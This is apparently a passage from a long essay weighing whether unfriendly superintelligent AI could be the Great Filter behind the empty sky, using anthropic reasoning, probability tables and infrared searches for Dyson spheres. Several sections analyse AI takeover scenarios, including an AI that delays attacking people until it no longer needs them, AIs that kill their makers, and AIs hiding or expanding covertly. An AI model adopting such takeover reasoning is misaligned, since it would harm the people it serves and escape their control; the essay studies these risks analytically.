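Some writers treat the silence as evidence that AI is not very dangerous to us. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a LessWrong post also published as *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, suggests that unfriendly AI can't be the most dangerous risk we face, because we see no sign of one consuming the resources of space. A reader of the post called this one of the best arguments against worrying about "paperclippers", AIs that would turn everything within reach into some trivial product. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* appeals to the Copernican principle, arguing that if an AI could take over the Earth, this has probably happened in countless other places, so astronomers should have seen stars suddenly brighten, dim or disappear.

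These arguments assume that many other civilisations have reached the point of building ASI. If none has, we should expect an empty sky however dangerous ASI is. We can't use the Copernican principle to show that there have been many, just as Bailey couldn't use it to rule out an early filter.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) might fill the gap. Under SIA, we should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they contain. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, used SIA to argue that much of the Great Filter is probably ahead of us. Suppose a galaxy has a million suitable planets. With an early filter, one of them produces a civilisation like ours. With a late filter, a thousand do, and nearly all of them then fail. If the two cases start out equally likely, SIA makes the late filter a thousand times more likely than the early one, because a thousand times as many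 civilisations reach our position.

Grace then applied SIA to AI. If an ASI from Earth is going to fill our part of the universe, nothing else can have filled it already. The whole Great Filter must then be behind us, so civilisations at our stage must be extremely rare. SIA favours hypotheses in which such civilisations are common, so it counts heavily against an expanding AI in our future, and just as heavily against humans peacefully settling the Galaxy. Grace thought the size of the filter was some evidence against both even without SIA, since a very large filter makes it more likely that a substantial part is still ahead.

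Under a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. The answer depends on whether that group includes AIs. If it does, we should think an AI expansion unlikely, because it would create vast numbers of later observers and make us improbably early. If the group includes only humans, the doomsday argument applies, and we should expect an AI to wipe us out and expand.

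### A worked update

A commenter on the "low-priority" post used made-up probabilities to show how much depends on the self-indication assumption (SIA). In the commenter's four scenarios, intelligent life is common and visible, is common but invisible, arises often but destroys itself, or is rare. It might be invisible because its probes keep a low profile to protect the environment, or because interstellar dust and gas shred even slow ships.

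| Hypothesis | Before looking | After seeing an empty sky | After also applying SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Common but self-destroying | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Rare | 70% | 87.5% | about 0% |

The empty sky rules out the first hypothesis, and dividing the others by the remaining 80% gives the third column. SIA then multiplies each result by the number of civilisations in our position. If there are a million times as many such civilisations when intelligent life is common as when it is rare, the probability that intelligent life is rare falls from 87.5% to about 0.0007%.

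An AI that takes over and visibly expands belongs in the first row, so it can't be what destroys civilisations in the third. SIA therefore makes this kind of AI takeover look unlikely, but raises the chance that civilisations like ours destroy themselves in some other way to 50%. A longer study by Grace (abstract in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric*, 2015) applied three such rules to the Great Filter. All three implied that human extinction is more likely than we would otherwise think, although the self-sampling assumption gave different results for some parameters.

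According to the abstract, the three rules are contentious and at most one is correct. The usual complaint about SIA is that it can make us almost certain of a theory just because it implies enormous numbers of observers, even with very little other evidence.

SIA also favours the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that simulated people with our experiences outnumber real ones by a billion to one. SIA multiplies the weight of that hypothesis by about a billion, which makes it roughly a thousand times more likely than the alternative. If we live in a simulation, powerful computers, and probably advanced AI, already exist outside it. We could then conclude very little from the empty sky, since it might be part of the program.

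Without SIA, the silence barely changes the estimated danger from AI. Suppose Earth has a 10% chance of producing an AI that takes over and expands if intelligent life is either visible or rare, and no chance in the other two cases. With the commenter's percentages, the total chance is 9% before we look at the sky and 8.75% afterwards. With SIA it falls to almost nothing, so any reassurance from the empty sky depends far more on SIA than on astronomy.

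One of Lewis's readers objected that AI could be overwhelmingly likely to kill us even if life had already passed an earlier filter. Another replied that this would be a disaster for humans but not a filter, because something from Earth would still colonise the galaxy. Lewis had already given an example of the first reader's scenario, in which one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ produces intelligent life and one civilisation in ten gets through the arrival of ASI safely. We would then see an empty sky and still have a 90% chance of not getting through safely.

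## Could a superintelligence leave no visible trace?

Anyone who argues that AI itself is the Great Filter has to explain how 10⁸ civilisations could have lost control of their AI without any of those AIs becoming visible to us. Each AI might be destroyed along with its makers, remain in its home system, spread without producing signs we can detect, or spread so fast that nobody sees it before it arrives.

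### AI that dies with its makers

An AI might become deadly before it can survive without people. Today's AI depends on power stations, chip factories and mines that people run, so an AI that killed those people would stop working when the spare parts ran out. The AI-driven war Garrett describes could end this way, and so could an AI takeover attempted too early. AI would then be a real filter, because it would destroy its makers and leave nothing that could spread.

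This explanation requires the catastrophe to come after AI can kill everyone but before it can survive without people. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) places the likely filter just before AI-run industry can repair and extend itself beyond its home planet, and guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point. An AI could outlive its makers with less industry than that, such as enough robots to keep the power stations running.

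An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason not to attack people until it no longer needs them. One that attacks sooner must be reckless, indifferent to its own survival, or a weapon following orders. Many AIs might fit that description, but such early attacks could explain the Fermi paradox only if nearly all AIs did.

A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested that machines might never become self-sufficient away from their home planet. Mining, recycling, energy production and expertise depend on one another, and the smallest industry that can keep itself going may be too big to fit on a starship. This limit could stop every civilisation, because it depends on engineering rather than anyone's choices. But it would stop peaceful civilisations too, so AI would not be the filter. Ivliev thinks partial copying, local repair and spare parts from older sites would be enough.

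*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) describes intelligent species that learn to control reproduction, have too few children and die out. Dougan's model projects that humanity would fall from 10.3 billion people in 2084 to about 10,000 around the year 3000 if women eventually average 1.35 children each. Machines do more and more of the work in this scenario, but they never become conscious or attack anyone, and they stop when nobody is left to use them. Dougan suggests that the absence of visible alien civilizations is a sign that machines don't become conscious.

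But it's unclear why a machine would need consciousness to expand. A self-copying probe needs working instructions, and its makers could launch it centuries before they died out. In Dougan's model, humanity lasts another 400 years even if fertility falls to 0.6 children per woman. Any group that kept having large families would eventually outnumber everyone else. If Dougan is right, the filter is a low birth rate, and AI merely fails to carry on afterwards.

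### AI that stays at home

An AI could also outlive its makers and have no interest in other stars. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagined an AI told to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It stimulates everyone's pleasure centres, works out how to blow up the Sun, and shuts down.

Another commenter replied that an AI trying to maximise its chance of success would still send out probes to make sure the job was finished, in case aliens somehow revived the Sun. Ivliev makes a similar argument about survival. Sending backups to other stars is rational if

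pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys everything in one place, V is the value of survival and knowledge to the civilisation, and c is the cost of the backups on the same scale. Ivliev thinks c would be so small that almost any positive p and V would justify sending some.

This is a good reply if the AI always prefers a slightly better chance of success, but it fails if the AI would accept a 99% chance rather than use more resources to reach 99.1%, or if the AI plans to switch itself off. An ASI with limited goals could therefore stay at home, but it is hard to explain why nearly all ASIs would have such goals. One commenter thought an AI that left the stars alone would probably be an attempt at a friendly AI, because its makers would have had to build in the restraint deliberately.

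In May 2026, the astronomer Sergey Popov proposed a more general reason in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. As Ivliev describes the argument, civilisations become too complex for their makers to manage, and they hand more of their strategic decisions to AI. If a civilisation wanted to settle the Galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would drop the idea.

Popov's AI would be a Great Filter in Hanson's sense because it prevents visible expansion, but it doesn't have to kill anyone, so it would be no evidence that AI is deadly. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on what you want. An AI could cancel the heroic crewed missions and still send backups and observatories, because those serve survival and knowledge. Some writers expect advanced civilisations to concentrate on computation rather than expansion, or to wait until the universe is colder and computation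 takes less energy. Ivliev similarly answers that they could do either and still send a few probes.

### Looking for waste heat

An AI that stays in its home star system can still be visible if it uses enough energy. For example, it could build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures a star's light. The collectors must release this energy as heat, and at 200 to 400 kelvin they glow most brightly at infrared wavelengths of about 10 to 20 micrometres.

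Project Hephaistos searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years for this glow and found seven small red stars with unexplained infrared light, which made up about 7–17% of their total output. In *Project Hephaistos* (2026), Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, including Garrett, then observed two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases, the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy that happened to appear about one arcsecond from the star. The older telescope's images were too blurred to separate the two.

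The infrared light from most of the seven candidates also appears slightly off-centre from the star, which suggests other background objects are responsible. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) mentions three more found since, but nobody has confirmed a Dyson sphere.

These results make it harder to believe that AIs usually stay in their home systems and use a lot of energy. If 10⁸ civilisations have arisen among the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, or one for every thousand stars, and each left an AI that still uses a tenth of its star's light, a sample of five million stars should include about 5,000 of these AIs. The search would miss some, partly because it excludes stars that look young and dusty, but it would have to miss nearly all of them to produce these results. AIs that stay in their home systems would therefore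 have to use little energy or switch themselves off.

An AI that filled a galaxy with energy collectors would make it glow in the infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) searched 129 nearby galaxies for this glow and compared its method with earlier work by Griffith, Lacki and Huang.

| Search | Sample | Waste heat it could reveal or limit |
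|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues, 2015 | about 100,000 extended sources | at least 50–80% of the starlight |
| Lacki, 2016 | about 3 million galaxies | all the starlight, from a galaxy hidden behind a very cold screen |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | about 20,000 galaxies | 1.7–2.9% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours |
| Curtis and colleagues, 2026 | 129 galaxies | 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies that form few stars |

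None of these searches found a galaxy-wide civilisation. Huang's limits may be less strict than they look, because the survey left out galaxies whose infrared colours resembled those of bursts of star formation or active black holes, and a galaxy full of Dyson spheres might have the same colours.

Curtis and colleagues instead modelled the stars, dust and black hole in each galaxy, using its brightness at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. They tested the method by adding artificial waste heat to the data. They could explain the light from all 129 galaxies without including Dyson spheres in the model. For galaxies that form few stars and have no dominant black hole, the typical upper limit on the share of starlight captured by Dyson spheres was below 0.3%.

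With such a small sample, though, Curtis and colleagues can conclude only that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms using a quarter of the starlight. Griffith's larger sample gives a tighter limit on extreme cases. If that survey would have detected every galaxy where a civilisation used most of the starlight, finding none in 100,000 means there are probably fewer than three per 100,000. Galaxy-filling AIs that use this much energy must be rare, at least in the nearby universe.

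### AI that spreads quietly

An expanding AI might not use much energy. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* describes an AI that ignores biological life. That could explain why nobody contacts us, but it explains the lack of technosignatures only if the AI is also hard to detect.

Ivliev argues that quiet expansion would be cheap. A 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of light speed has a kinetic energy of

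½mv² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

That is about as much energy as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. Launch losses and slowing down at the destination would add to the energy needed. The probe would cross the Galaxy in about 10⁷ years, roughly a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

An AI could reach the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light years by launching one probe a year for 10,000 years. Ivliev estimates that if each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be a million to a billion sites within a few million years. None of these sites would need to enclose a star.

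Quiet expansion explains why we don't see waste heat, but it doesn't make AI a filter, because the AI has still spread. It also doesn't explain why there are no probes here. Ivliev concludes that the lack of local artefacts is still evidence against quiet expansion, since even one old civilisation that expanded this way should have left some in or near the Solar System. Ivliev thinks the simplest explanation is that no such civilisation arose within reach of us.

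How much we can infer from the absence of known alien artefacts depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls this work a "much-neglected" area of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Traces of old mining on asteroids would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. Ellery suggests looking on the Moon for artefacts buried with asteroid resources, or for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium left by nuclear reactors.

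The search for artefacts on the Moon is only beginning. Centauri Dreams' *interstellar probes moving beyond bracewell* (2026) describes AI models that search Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter pictures and have already identified debris from human missions. The sharpest pictures show details about half a metre across, so a 10 kg probe might appear as only a dot, and a buried one would be invisible.

Suppose the searches so far had a 1% chance of finding a probe that was there. Finding nothing would multiply the odds that one exists by 0.99, which hardly changes them. So Ivliev is right that finding no artefacts is evidence, but it is very weak evidence against small, inactive probes. It is much stronger evidence against an AI that takes planets apart, because we would have noticed that without searching.

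AIs might also hide from each other. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* compared this to a game with 100 players in separate rooms. One player is the strongest, but nobody knows which. Each player chooses to hide or expand. If the strongest expands, it wins a large prize and the others get nothing. If the strongest hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing.

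Suppose the other 99 players hide. A player who expands then has a 1% chance of winning the large prize, while one who hides is certain to get the small one. On average, expanding is better if the large prize is more than 100 times the small one. The Galaxy has 100 billion stars, so an AI that only wanted as many resources as possible would gamble on expanding. Only a very cautious AI would hide, and one bold AI would end the silence if it turned out to be the strongest.

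Another commenter suggests that the first civilisation to spread could have buried outposts on every planet, ready to destroy anyone who tried to convert the Galaxy into something else. That single hidden civilisation would explain why millions of later ones all failed to expand. There is no evidence for this, though, and the outposts would be the filter whether or not AI killed anyone.

### AI that spreads too fast to see

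A fast enough AI could arrive almost as soon as its light. If it starts D light years away and travels at speed v, the time between the first light and the AI's arrival is

warning time in years = D × (c/v − 1)

where c is the speed of light. An AI crossing 100,000 light years at 99.9% of light speed arrives only about 100 years after its light. At half the speed of light, it arrives 100,000 years after.

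People can only look for alien AIs from places that no alien AI has yet destroyed. Because of this selection effect, the faster AIs spread, the less likely any surviving observer is to see one. If an AI spreads in all directions at speed v, and c is the speed of light, the AI has already filled a fraction (v/c)³ of the sphere its light has reached. Observers could see it coming only from the rest of that sphere. This formula ignores the expansion of the universe.

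| Speed of expansion | Warning across 100,000 light years | Share of the lit region still untouched |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 900,000 years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 100,000 years | 87.5% |
| 90% | 11,000 years | 27% |
| 99% | 1,000 years | 3% |
| 99.9% | 100 years | 0.3% |

The commenter who suggested 99.9% pointed out that particle accelerators already push particles much closer to the speed of light, but a probe would also have to survive the trip and stop at the other end. Accelerating a 10 kg probe to 99.9% of light speed would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ joules, over 400,000 times the energy of Ivliev's slow probe. If probes stopped for ten years every 100 light years to build more probes, their average speed would fall to about 91% of light speed. An AI could avoid the stops by launching a probe directly to each destination.

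Even if all this is possible, fast expansion can't explain how 10⁸ civilisations arose in our Galaxy before us. Another commenter replied that if intelligent life were common and expanded this fast, most civilisations that see empty skies would live much earlier in cosmic history, before anyone had taken the available planets.

At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation a century, even if only one in a million produced a fast AI, the first should appear after about 100 million years. It could fill the Galaxy 100,000 years later, leaving no room for new civilisations. Our civilisation would have had to arise before then, but it arose billions of years later. Speed could still hide an AI that started in another galaxy and hasn't reached us, but something else must then explain why none started in ours.

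*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* supposes that an AI could travel faster than light. The first civilisation to build one might then prevent observers from arising anywhere else, so we should expect to be the first or very nearly the first. The post lists several weaknesses, including that faster-than-light travel may be impossible and that the universe may be too large to fill.

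The "grabby aliens" model, which Hanson and three co-authors published in 2021, gives a reason to think we are early. If intelligent life requires n very hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them grows roughly as time to the power n. Some stars will last trillions of years, so if their planets stay habitable, most advanced life should appear long after now. Hanson and colleagues explain our earliness by supposing that "loud" civilisations spread quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy, and stop new civilisations from arising there, so a civilisation like ours must arise before they arrive. Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022), a review of the paper, traces the approach to S. Jay Olson, who began modelling expanding civilisations in 2015.

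The model has three adjustable numbers. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They set the rate at which loud civilisations appear by assuming that today's date is typical of the dates when they appear. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we don't see any loud civilisations. They conclude that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. The calculation is the same whether the civilisations are biological or AIs that have replaced their makers.

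This makes an expanding AI compatible with an empty sky, but it doesn't make AI the filter. Loud civilisations are so rare in the model that most of the filter must come before them. Hanson and colleagues calculate that for even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our Galaxy, only about one quiet civilisation in 10,000 can become loud. Scaling that ratio, if there have been 10⁸ others, only about one in a trillion can. An AI filter would have to stop all the rest from becoming loud.

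Ivliev objects that the model assumes expanding civilisations are easy to see. If they are quiet, an empty sky is weaker evidence of how far they have spread. Hanson and colleagues allow for civilisations that change the appearance of their regions only subtly. Those civilisations could be expanding more slowly, in which case we should be able to find the edges of their territory as long circular arcs across the sky.
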